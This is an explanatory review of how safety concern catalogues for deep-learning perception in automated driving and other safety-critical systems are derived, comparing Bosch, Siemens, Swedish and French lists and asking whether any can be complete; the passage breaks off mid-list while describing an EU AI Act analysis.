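# Safety concern catalogues for machine-learning perception: how they are derived and whether they can be complete

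## What a safety concern catalogue is and what "complete" could mean

A safety concern catalogue is a list of the underlying problems that can make a machine-learning component unsafe. Typical entries are poor labels in the training data and brittleness, the tendency of a trained model to change its output sharply after a small change in its input. Engineers publish these lists so that other projects can reuse them. Much of the work concerns automated driving, where software has to use cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify what is on the road ahead.

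That software usually contains a deep neural network (DNN), a layered model that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its output matches the marks. This method is attractive because it needs no written description of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody could give in full, but the lack of a description is also a difficulty. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a study of a driverless regional train, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe a "semantic gap" between what a system should do and what its specification covers. They trace it to parameters that no developer sets directly and to surroundings too complicated to specify.

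Engineers narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they design the system for, such as weather, region, time of day and type of road. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a human pilot judges when conditions have become too extreme to fly. A vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own limits and respond safely when events suddenly push it outside them.

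Traditional functional safety, covered by ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software defect. But a network can overlook a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 addresses such cases under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a built-in limitation in either specification or performance. For an object detector, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the respective examples of a detection range poorly chosen for the operational design domain (ODD) and a detection rate that is too low.

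The results of this work go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, centred on a safety case, on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes rules under which manufacturers would document a comprehensive safety case for the whole driving task and keep reporting after deployment. Anyone writing a safety case for a perception network has to decide which problems it must address, and a catalogue provides a ready-made list.

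### From a safety concern to a car that does not stop

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds safety concerns to the start of the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. In its example, a car approaches an intersection with a stop sign, and the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker has designed to mislead the network. The safety concern is brittleness, and the resulting functional insufficiency is that certain visual changes can flip the network's prediction. This insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, here the patch, activates it. The network then misses the sign, which is an output insufficiency. The car may then drive on without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour. Other output insufficiencies include "ghost" objects that are not there and wrong predictions of where a road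 user will go (*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, 2024).

Any step in the chain may fail to lead to the next. In another example from Abrecht and colleagues, the network encounters a kind of stop sign unlike anything in its training data. If it misclassifies the sign as a different one that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that one missed video frame may cause a momentary lack of braking, which harder braking afterwards can make up for. But a detector that keeps missing the same obstacle as the car approaches can cause a collision. A catalogue entry therefore describes a possible, indirect cause of harm.

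A catalogue lists causes rather than wrong outputs because an engineer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. In both stop-sign cases, the network fails to recognise the sign. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues suggest adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) or combining several sensors. For the unfamiliar sign, they suggest monitoring for inputs unlike the training data.

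An unforeseen triggering condition can still fall under a listed concern. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, because their makers did not foresee them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to classify the rider as a pedestrian. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) does not mention scooters, but it lists the general concern that the world drifts away from the data over time. In this way, a short catalogue can cover an unlimited number of triggering conditions. ISO 21448 separately requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios, the risk left after all planned measures, is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field.

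### Two definitions of a safety concern

Willers and colleagues, all at the car supplier Bosch, defined safety concerns in 2020 as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system". A concern could be either a direct root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box-like characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues, a Bosch team that included two of the 2020 authors, narrowed the definition to a source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN.

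Related terms have also changed. The 2020 paper followed a 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 and used the term "triggering event". ISO then reworked the definitions for the 2022 edition, mainly to clarify the hazard model. ISO has listed that edition for revision since October 2025, so the terms may well change again.

The narrower 2024 definition makes it unclear whether a catalogue should include entries about what engineers can know about a network. A network that nobody can interpret may still detect stop signs well, but its opacity makes it harder to argue that it will. Opacity plainly belongs on a list under the 2020 definition, but its place is doubtful under the 2024 one. Abrecht and colleagues still keep "incomprehensibility" as an entry on the ground that it limits the safety argument, which is the older criterion.

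Data leakage, where nearly identical frames end up in both the training and test sets, is a similar case because it mainly makes the measured performance unreliable. One can argue that such entries belong because poor evaluation lets an insufficiency remain until release, but then "source" has a looser meaning than the definition suggests. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the broad 2020 wording, under which they list both lack of explainability and poor model design choices.

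The choice of definition therefore partly determines what counts as missing. If a new catalogue has no entry for opacity, a reviewer using the broad definition will report an omission, while one using the narrow definition may consider the exclusion correct. Slow computation is harder to classify. A prediction that arrives too late can do the same damage as a wrong one, and Abrecht and colleagues cite earlier work that treats efficiency as an insufficiency in its own right. But they discuss it under performance evaluation, as one more property to measure, so someone who reads only the headings of their list would call it missing.

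Scope has the same effect. The 2024 list covers supervised perception networks without recurrence or feedback loops, so problems specific to recurrent networks (which carry information from one input to the next) are excluded by design.

### Why a missing entry matters

Before anyone releases a driving system, Willers and colleagues want an argument that its developers have found, understood and mitigated all of its safety concerns. Because the argument covers all concerns, it holds only if the list of them is complete.

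The train study shows how much hangs on it. Schnitzer and colleagues turn each concern into goals, each goal into requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met, and each requirement into evidence. Take inaccurate labels for a network that finds the track in camera images. One goal is to establish how much labelling errors matter. Engineers train the same model twice, once on accurate labels (F_acc) and once on inaccurate ones (F_inacc), then test both on a separate, accurately labelled dataset. The requirement is

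|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε

where PI is a performance score, here based on the overlap between the predicted and the true track, and ε is a threshold that the team fixes beforehand.

A concern that nobody listed gets no goal, test or evidence in this procedure. Schnitzer and colleagues collect everything in a table, which lets engineers spot a listed concern that still lacks a countermeasure. But an unlisted concern has no row in the table, so the finished safety case doesn't reveal the gap.

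A single entry can also be incomplete. For lack of robustness, the same team names six conditions that the track detector must withstand: sensor noise, bad light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometrical distortion. They acknowledge that it is difficult to assert that these are all the relevant conditions, and they require a separate search for unknown ones. They also say that addressing every concern would not produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

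General practice in the car industry makes it more important that the list is complete. Koopman and Widen describe manufacturers as identifying hazards, reducing the risk of each to a reasonable level and then deeming the system safe. ISO 21448 acknowledges that specifications can have gaps, but in their reading it still presumes that developers can make them complete enough before deployment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a checklist as a source of typical requirements for a machine-learning component, but leaves it to experts to review whether the list is sufficient.

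In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analysed a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse of a general AI model. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, assuming that the components were independent and all necessary. A different structure might require less. Even so, 99.3% would be a high level of confidence for those experts to have that a list leaves nothing out.

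### Four meanings of "complete"

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) splits what he calls the completeness question in two: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? The answer to the second part depends on what "everything" means, which can be at least four things in claims about catalogues.

A list can be complete relative to a named set of papers, standards or laws, meaning that it covers every concern in them. For example, Abrecht and colleagues map each of the nine concerns of 2020 onto one or more of their own fourteen, so a reader can confirm in a few minutes that they dropped none. This check is exact, but it cannot find concerns that the sources left out.

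Completeness can also be relative to a model of the system, or of its life cycle from data collection to operation. Analysts then go through every part of the model and ask what could go wrong with it. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* derives ten hazards for a car's communications bus from a description of the bus, the controllers attached to it and the messages they send. For instance, a message may be lost, be corrupted or fall outside its time slot. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, recommends a strict version of this method. Analysts should write down all the objects, properties and relations in the system, treat as hazards whatever this vocabulary can express, and show that they have listed every such hazard. They should then ask which phenomena the criterion does not cover. In the bus example, these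 would include anything the driver does, because the vocabulary has no term for a driver.

Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, replied in the same discussion that this secures only internal completeness. Problems can lie outside the bounds of the analysis, or disappear when analysts simplify the world into a model. Rae later argued that the more effort goes into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world and the more likely the safety problems are to be somewhere else. Neither side gave comparative data. Rae offered the original remarks as opinion and experience, and Ladkin's assurance that the method works also rests on practice. For perception networks, though, Rae's worry seems the more pressing. Engineers describe the ODD in terms such as rain or road type, while the network receives pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues concede that detailed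 specification becomes impossible at that level.

A claim of completeness can also be limited to a date. A catalogue from January 2020 might contain everything that specialists knew then and still lack entries that a reader now expects. This standard is fair to the authors but poor for judging a car, which faces the hazards present when it drives. It is also hard to apply, because an entry may be missing for reasons other than the limits of knowledge at the time. In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues added an entry on choices in model building, such as the loss function (the score that training minimises). Textbooks had covered overfitting and related training problems long before 2020, but the earlier paper had treated the training process as a black box, so at least part of the gap came from a decision about what to examine.

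Passengers care about completeness relative to everything that could cause harm, and nobody has a general procedure for checking that. Willers and colleagues write that developers can find the unknown problems of such networks only "by chance", in randomly collected field data. Hazard analysts widely believe that they cannot tell whether they have found every hazard. *What is System Safety?* disagrees in part, because some ways of enumerating hazards sometimes let analysts tell, but it still advises them to stay open to having missed something important.

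Standards differ on what counts as harm, so what a complete catalogue should cover is unsettled. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 defines harm only as injury to people, whereas UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, includes damage to property and the environment. They also describe robotaxis that delayed emergency crews by stopping in place to avoid a crash, a kind of loss that current safety terms do not primarily cover.

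Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, made the more modest demand that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. Completeness relative to a set of papers, a system model or a date can meet that demand, provided the catalogue specifies the reference used.

### How the size of an entry changes the count

The number of entries in a catalogue is weak evidence of its completeness, because authors choose how finely to divide the material. For example, Abrecht and colleagues list "distributional shift over time" and "domain mismatch" separately. The first covers changes in the world, such as seasons, fashions and new vehicles. The second covers differences in how people capture and process data, such as using another camera or synthetic images. In both cases the network receives data unlike its training data, and methods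 for detecting drift may work for both. Abrecht and colleagues considered merging the two concerns but kept them separate, because a changing context lies outside the technical system and developers cannot control it.

Merging the two concerns would have reduced the catalogue from fourteen entries to thirteen, and splitting domain mismatch into camera differences and synthetic data would have increased it to fifteen, but neither change would have affected which problems it covered. A longer catalogue therefore doesn't necessarily cover more. When a catalogue grows from one edition to the next, some of the added entries may be new problems and others may be finer divisions of old ones.

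Coarse entries also make completeness too easy to achieve. A catalogue whose only entry was "the network may be wrong" would cover every perception error, but no engineer could derive a test from it. Schnitzer and colleagues offer a sensible working rule, which is to keep dividing a concern until a metric can produce meaningful evidence about each part.

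## Lists drawn up by experts

The most direct way to draw up a catalogue is to ask people who build or assess machine-learning systems what can go wrong, which researchers call expert elicitation. The organisers choose whom to invite and give them something to react to, such as a question, an example system or an existing list. They then merge overlapping proposals, word the entries and, ideally, keep a record. All of these choices affect the result. Perception engineers, for example, will probably think of different problems from certification specialists. Without a record of rejected proposals, later readers cannot tell whether a missing concern was considered and dropped or never raised.

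### From nine concerns to fourteen

In January 2020, Willers and colleagues at Bosch published a list of nine safety concerns. One is dependence on labelling quality. Others reflect the demands of driving, such as the concern that standard metrics ignore safety. An average score counts missing a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as missing one directly in front of the car, although the distant error hardly matters at 30 km/h. Another concern is that networks often report high confidence in wrong predictions, which leaves the vehicle without a reliable signal for when to rely more on another sensor or begin an emergency manoeuvre.

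In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues reorganised the nine concerns into fourteen and sorted them into four categories by source, partly so that an organisation could assign them to the right teams. The table shows the full mapping.

| Category | Concern in 2024 | Concern in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Extended |
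| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data distribution (as above) | Extended |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data | Kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality | Kept |
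| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Data distribution (as above) | Extended |
| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | Data distribution (as above) | Extended |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | None | New |
| DNN characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information | Extended |
| DNN characteristics | Brittleness | Brittleness of DNNs | Kept |
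| DNN characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour | Kept |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Extended |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Kept |

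The catalogue grew from nine concerns to 14. Six stayed the same, three became six, and two were new. Most of the growth came from splitting the data-distribution concern into four. The first two are that engineers cannot specify every relevant detail of the world and that a finite dataset will not cover all of it. The other two are that the data may contain too few examples of some groups, such as wheelchair users, or may come from a different camera than the one in the car. The 2020 entry had already mentioned incomplete descriptions, bias and varying sensor positions, so the split made known problems easier to find and assign but did little to widen the catalogue's coverage.

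The other two extensions added more. The entry on confidence now distinguishes uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model and includes a warning that some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify even for the whole system. The entry on metrics now covers the choice of test images, because a test set full of large, unobstructed objects can hide poor performance on difficult ones.

Even the "kept" entries changed somewhat. In 2020, brittleness covered noise, weather, rotated objects and deliberate attacks. The 2024 text adds detections that flicker on and off between consecutive video frames, which can confuse the software that tracks objects over time. The headings alone do not show this addition.

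### Why two concerns came late

The entry on model building covers the choices developers make when training a network. A common loss function, for instance, does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give the dangerous error more weight. They can also use adversarial training to make the network less brittle, but this may reduce performance on ordinary images. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to justify such choices with evidence about their side effects.

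The 2020 Bosch paper left these choices out by treating training as a black box, but others in the field were already examining it. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) named the network's architecture and the training process among the causes of DNN weaknesses. Schlicht, who worked at Volkswagen, had also reviewed the Bosch paper. It is unknown whether the subject came up in that review, but people involved with the list clearly had access to the idea.

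The entry on misalignment concerns differences between what developers want a network to do, what they specify and what it does. Two networks can achieve the same score in training and still fail in different situations, because the score captures only part of what the developers wanted. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the entry should be left out because intentions and requirements belong to systems and safety engineering. This seems the most likely reason the 2020 list lacked the entry, though they do not say so. They included it in 2024 because training creates much of a network's specification implicitly, so machine-learning engineers have to work on the problem with systems and safety engineers. By then, research on alignment between human intentions and model behaviour had also drawn attention to the problem.

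Both omissions seem to lie at the edges of a perception engineer's job. If so, inviting people from neighbouring teams would have helped more than inviting more perception engineers.

### What the Bosch authors recorded

Willers and colleagues describe related research but do not explain how they arrived at nine concerns. In their acknowledgements, they thank two reviewers and the consortium of a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving. Abrecht and colleagues disclose slightly more, attributing the revised list to discussions among experts in automated driving and safe AI, and its changes to feedback from engineers involved in the work.

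Neither paper gives the number of experts consulted, the questions they were asked or the way the authors settled disagreements. They also give no stopping rule, such as continuing until several interviews in a row produce no new concern. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the experts had run out of ideas at fourteen entries or the authors had decided that the list was long enough.

Abrecht and colleagues explain that they let entries overlap, as the two on shifting data do, because a remedy for the shared part helps with both. This is sensible for a working tool. But they also call the list "comprehensive", and they give little support for that claim when they describe their method.

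### Whether a slow network deserves an entry

Sämann and colleagues divide DNN weaknesses into lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. An implausible output might place a pedestrian somewhere physically impossible. Efficiency includes inference latency (the time a network needs for a prediction), the number of operations and the memory required. It matters for safety partly because a car's computing hardware is limited, so a demanding network may leave no capacity for a backup network. They claim that these five categories cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively, which is easier to defend when the categories are so broad.

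Abrecht and colleagues leave latency to the evaluation stage. They describe the five categories as missing properties of a network and intend their own list to contain the underlying sources of such weaknesses. This distinction is hard to apply consistently: brittleness is also a property of a network, yet it has its own entry in their list.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) still treats efficiency as a separate limitation. Its hazard analysis includes a delayed perception response that prevents the car from braking or steering in time, and the corresponding safety goal is to deliver perception information within safety-critical deadlines. A separate entry seems better for teams that derive safety goals from a catalogue's headings, as Schnitzer and colleagues did for their train. Without one, a team would set a timing goal only if someone noticed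 a few sentences in the text on evaluation.

### Workshops with the Swedish car industry

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account of how experts were consulted. The project brought together the research institute RISE, two Volvo companies and two engineering firms. In the first phase, the partners held six monthly workshops on DNNs for vehicle perception. The researchers also reviewed the academic literature and presented their findings at the fourth and sixth workshops, so the later discussions were not independent of published work.

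As a common starting point, the organisers used the simple example of a camera system that detects animals. The system can detect an animal correctly, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly report nothing. Participants wanted it to avoid misses and false alarms in rain, at dusk and in sun glare, because a missed animal may lead to a collision and needless emergency braking may cause a car behind to hit the vehicle.

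Three themes emerged. The most prominent was robustness, including the choice of training data. Because the project included makers of both cars and trucks, participants discussed whether images from a car's camera could train a system for a truck, whose camera sits higher. A group of car makers alone might not have thought of this. The second theme was how to combine a network with conventional software. Participants favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that checks whether an input resembles the training data and, if it does not, hands control to software without machine learning. The third was testing and verification. ISO 26262 requires complete test coverage of software, but participants did not know what this should mean for a deep neural network.

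People who agreed on a heading did not always agree on what it meant. Borg and colleagues report that robustness, despite its technical definition, often came to mean "something you can trust" in the discussions. They call for a separate study of what the industry means by the word. A catalogue entry based on such discussions could suggest consensus while its users test for different things.

Borg and colleagues describe the workshops as ad hoc, with limited traceability and replicability, and do not report how many people attended. They supplemented the workshops with a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly in the automotive sector and 14 in aerospace. Respondents rated seven categories of challenge that the researchers had derived from the literature. They rated robustness highest, with 29 calling it extremely important, whereas academic work had focused more on the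 lack of transparency and on "state-space explosion", which means having far too many possible inputs to test.

The survey also suggests that the choice of experts affects which concerns seem important. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency (rank correlation 0.61) and state-space explosion (0.54) higher. None considered themselves a machine-learning expert, and they were recruited through the project's network and LinkedIn groups. In response to an open question at the end, respondents raised further challenges, including uncertain sensor data and a knowledge gap between industry and regulators.

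### A French working group and two aerospace committees

The best-documented of these processes is that of a Toulouse working group on the certification of machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists 28 contributors from eleven organisations, including Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, and sixteen reviewers of the second version, one of them from the European aviation regulator EASA.

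The group first asked what properties a machine-learning system should have for certification. Members discussed definitions in light of the literature and existing standards, and settled on eight properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. They regarded these as necessary but not sufficient.

They then used three kinds of analysis to find out what makes the properties hard to achieve:

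- They went through a typical development process and looked for decisions that could introduce a fault, such as setting all of a network's weights to zero before training. They had hoped to trace each fault to its effect on safety, but this proved intractable because training is so opaque, so they traced faults to the eight properties instead.
- They looked for conventional technology that raises similar difficulties and has already passed certification. One example was the Kalman filter, a statistical method for estimating an aircraft's position.
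- They started from machine-learning techniques with a desirable property and asked where engineers could use them. Decision trees, for instance, are easy to explain because each prediction follows a visible series of choices.

The result was a list of seven main challenges. Six correspond to properties on the first list, and the seventh is probabilistic assessment. Auditability and maintainability are not listed separately, but Delseny and colleagues say the properties left off the list can often be linked to one of the seven.

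Their statement of scope is especially useful for finding gaps. It excludes cybersecurity and most questions of implementation, including whether response times are predictable, so a reader can see that the group knew about timing problems and chose not to examine them. The Bosch authors also state the limits of their scope, but say much less about who took part. Even the French document has no list of rejected properties and no stopping rule, and its authors call it a snapshot of unfinished work.

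For SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page statement of concerns, experts instead reviewed existing aerospace standards to assess whether they were compatible with typical machine-learning development. This approach is good at exposing requirements that no longer make sense, but it could easily miss a hazard unrelated to any existing requirement. According to AIN (2021), SAE's G-34 committee wrote the document jointly with the WG-114 committee of its European counterpart, Eurocae. Some members of the Toulouse group were also involved in WG-114, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

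### What experts know and what they overlook

Expert groups can contribute experience that is hard to find in research papers, such as the question about truck cameras. Willers and colleagues warn that developers tend to keep training until a network meets its targets on the test data, which makes the final score too optimistic. People inside a development team are well placed to notice such habits. The Toulouse group could also explain how aviation authorities gain confidence in commercial processors that are too complex to inspect fully, partly by looking at long and widespread use. It judged that this would rarely work for a network built for one specific task, because such a network lacks that history.

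Experts can also correct a list after people have used it. Bosch added its two new entries after feedback from engineers, which is good evidence that elicitation works better when it is repeated than when it is limited to a single meeting.

The main weakness of expert lists is that people who know one another's work may overlook the same things. The overlaps between the Bosch and Volkswagen authors, and between the two aviation-related groups, show that these circles can be fairly small. A tenth expert from the same circle may add little, though a longer list of names looks more convincing.

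Hospital studies give some idea of how much a list depends on who wrote it. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day about a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. Each had five participants with matching professional backgrounds, and both used the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's work. One group answered "what if" questions for two hours and identified 61 risks. The other spent six hours examining how each step could fail and identified 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks that the clinic had already found through incident analyses, staff interviews and board meetings.

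The method and the participants both differed between the workshops, so the study cannot show which caused the disagreement. Counting the overlap also required judgement. Two researchers who independently decided which risks matched agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They eventually added a category for partial matches, such as when one group had listed patients' transport needs and the other had listed special requirements in general. Comparing safety concern catalogues involves the same difficulty in deciding which entries match.

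Experts can miss even common problems. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had listed possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. The researchers compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem, which neither team had listed. The numbers are small, and staff report only a fraction of incidents. Still, omitted doses were an ordinary event in the participants' own workplace, so the teams probably did not miss them for lack of exposure.

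These results may not carry over exactly to perception networks. A hospital team can follow a patient's treatment step by step, but much of what a network does is hidden even from its developers, so there is little reason to expect DNN experts to do better. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, and Shebl and colleagues suggest giving teams audits and incident reports to supplement their own experience.

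## Lists compiled from papers and legal texts

A group of experts can list only the problems its members remember or work out together, so researchers who want a broader base draw on what others have written. They search for documents, apply rules about which to include, copy out every problem they describe, merge entries that mean the same thing and sort the results into categories.

An entry can be lost at any of these steps. The search terms may not match a document, or an inclusion rule may exclude it. A reviewer may merge a specific problem into a vaguer one, or discard it because it fits no category. But reviewers can record each decision, which gives later readers a better chance of finding where an entry was lost.

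### Twenty-four hazards and their sources

An annex to the EU's machinery directive lists hazards of machines. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, all at Siemens, wanted to give developers of AI systems a similar list. In *AI Hazard Management* (2023), they compiled 24 "AI hazards" from research papers and standards. They define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality, which makes it nearly the same thing as a safety concern. Schnitzer later reused the 24 hazards in the safety case for the driverless train.

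Each hazard has a position on three axes. The life-cycle axis gives the stages at which the hazard can arise: scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), modelling (3), evaluation and deployment (4), and monitoring and maintenance (5).

A hazard's mode determines how to deal with it. Engineers can measure a technical hazard such as overfitting by comparing a model's performance on training and validation data. Metrics also exist for a socio-technical hazard such as discriminatory data, but choosing among them requires a judgement about social values. Procedural hazards, such as a badly chosen model, come from people's decisions and have no metric. A developer might instead write down the reasons for a choice and have a second person check them.

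A problem's level shows who should address it. The AI developer is mainly responsible for problems in the software (system level), while problems that involve the whole application, including its hardware and surroundings, need a more diverse group.

| Hazard | Stages | Mode | Level | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
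| Inappropriate degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Insufficient development documentation | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 3 |
| Inappropriate transparency to end users | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Missing hardware requirements | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
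| Untrustworthy data source | 2 | Procedural | System | 1 |
| Lack of data understanding | 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Discriminative data bias | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
| Harm to users' data privacy | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
| Incorrect data labels | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Insufficient data representation | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
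| Problems of synthetic data | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Inappropriate data splitting | 2 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Poor model design choices | 1, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Over- and underfitting | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Lack of explainability | 3 | Socio-technical | System | 4 |
| Unreliability in corner cases | 3 | Technical | System | 3 |
| Lack of robustness | 3 | Technical | System | 4 |
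| Uncertainty concerns | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Operational data issues | 4 | Technical | Application | 1 |
| Data drift | 5 | Technical | System | 4 |
| Concept drift | 5 | Technical | System | 3 |

Data drift means that the inputs change over time, while concept drift means that the relation between an input and the correct output changes.

The team cites 21 works for the 24 hazards. Five of these works account for 36 of the 55 citations, while 13 are cited for only one hazard each. A review of sources of AI risk by Steimers and Schneider is cited for the most hazards, nine, followed by the 2020 Bosch paper with eight. Going by these references, a reviewer who read only the five most-cited works would have missed five hazards, including problems with synthetic data and the choice of an untrustworthy data source.

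The references for each entry are incomplete. The Bosch paper includes unreliable confidence information and incomprehensible behaviour among its nine concerns, yet the Siemens list does not cite it for uncertainty or lack of explainability. The references seem intended to support each entry, not to count every work that mentions it. Using them to estimate statistically how many hazards are missing would first require rereading the 21 works and adding the missing references.

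Some of the sources also share authors. Abrecht, lead author on the 2024 Bosch catalogue, worked on both the 2020 Bosch paper and *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2022), a survey led by Houben that is a source for seven hazards. The Siemens team cites both works for corner cases, robustness, data drift and concept drift, so these four hazards have less independent support than the number of references suggests.

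Merging also lost some detail. The Bosch list had a separate entry for metrics that ignore safety. The closest of the 24 hazards is inadequate planning of performance requirements, where the Siemens team says only that metrics should be meaningful for the intended functionality. A project could meet that requirement without giving dangerous errors more weight than other errors.

### A list shaped by a power grid

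Schnitzer and colleagues wanted their list to cover hazards that could occur "in any scenario". They explained that they consolidated this first version around the requirements of one industrial use case, so it mainly covers hazards of deep neural networks. They expected to find more hazards in further use cases.

The use case is a network that looks for high-impedance ground faults in a power grid, which can start wildfires and are hard to detect, even for specialists. The network reads voltage and current measurements over time and alerts a person. Perception engineers should be careful with the list, because the requirements that shaped it came from a system that has no camera and leaves the final decision to a person. The team gives no search terms, inclusion rules or rejected candidates, so a reader cannot tell whether a hazard is missing because it was absent from the literature or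 because it was not relevant to the power grid.

A project team that uses the list filters it in two further steps. The team first selects the hazards that belong to the current life-cycle stage. Domain experts and data scientists then remove those that are irrelevant to the application and document their reasons. In the power-grid example, they exclude discriminative data bias because the network receives only voltages and currents, a reason that is hard to dispute.

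Filtering by stage is riskier. The authors assign data drift only to stage 5, so a team that applied the filter strictly would not consider it during modelling. Yet in the same example, they advise developers to prepare for foreseeable drift before deployment, because grids differ in temperature and humidity. The example was also only a simulation. The authors interviewed the lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total and worked through four of the 24 hazards, so the example cannot show whether the list was sufficient.

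### From "complete" to "alongside other resources"

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022), in *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, aimed for a "practical and complete list" for deep-learning systems that process images. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu criticised earlier lists as either too vague for practical use or too shallow to address every concern. They looked for the underlying causes of faults at each stage of a network's development and use, and arrived at nine:

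- incomplete dataset
- inadequate dataset
- insufficient or noisy dataset
- ill-matched architecture
- unfitting metrics
- incompatible benchmarks
- black-box behaviour
- defective hardware
- hostile environment

Neither Bosch list has an entry for defective hardware, probably because engineers usually handle broken components under traditional functional safety. Both lists do, however, have an entry for changes in the world after training, which none of the nine headings mentions.

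Two years later, Bakhshi Germi's doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), reduced the list to eight entries by merging metrics and benchmarks. The thesis recommends using the list "alongside other resources" to build a safety case, which is a more modest aim than completeness and easier to defend.

Willers and colleagues at Bosch had raised a similar doubt in 2020, when they remarked that the validity of a list Adler and colleagues had compiled from the literature remained to be shown. The criticism is reasonable, since several papers may mention a problem that doesn't matter in a real vehicle, and none may mention one that does. But it applies equally to the nine concerns that Willers and colleagues listed themselves, because they didn't describe how they derived them.

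### Working backwards from the EU AI Act

A law has clear boundaries, whereas a literature review is hard to end because there is always another paper to read. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) made use of this in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, a study of the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI. Articles 8 to 15 set out requirements for high-risk systems but don't list the risks behind them, so the team worked backwards from each requirement to the problem it addresses.

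They first split the articles into single requirements, using the numbered paragraphs and the verbs "shall", "must" and "may" as boundaries. This produced 111 candidates. They then removed 24 in four groups:

- four from Article 8, which only tells providers to comply with the articles that follow
- seven permissions worded with "may"
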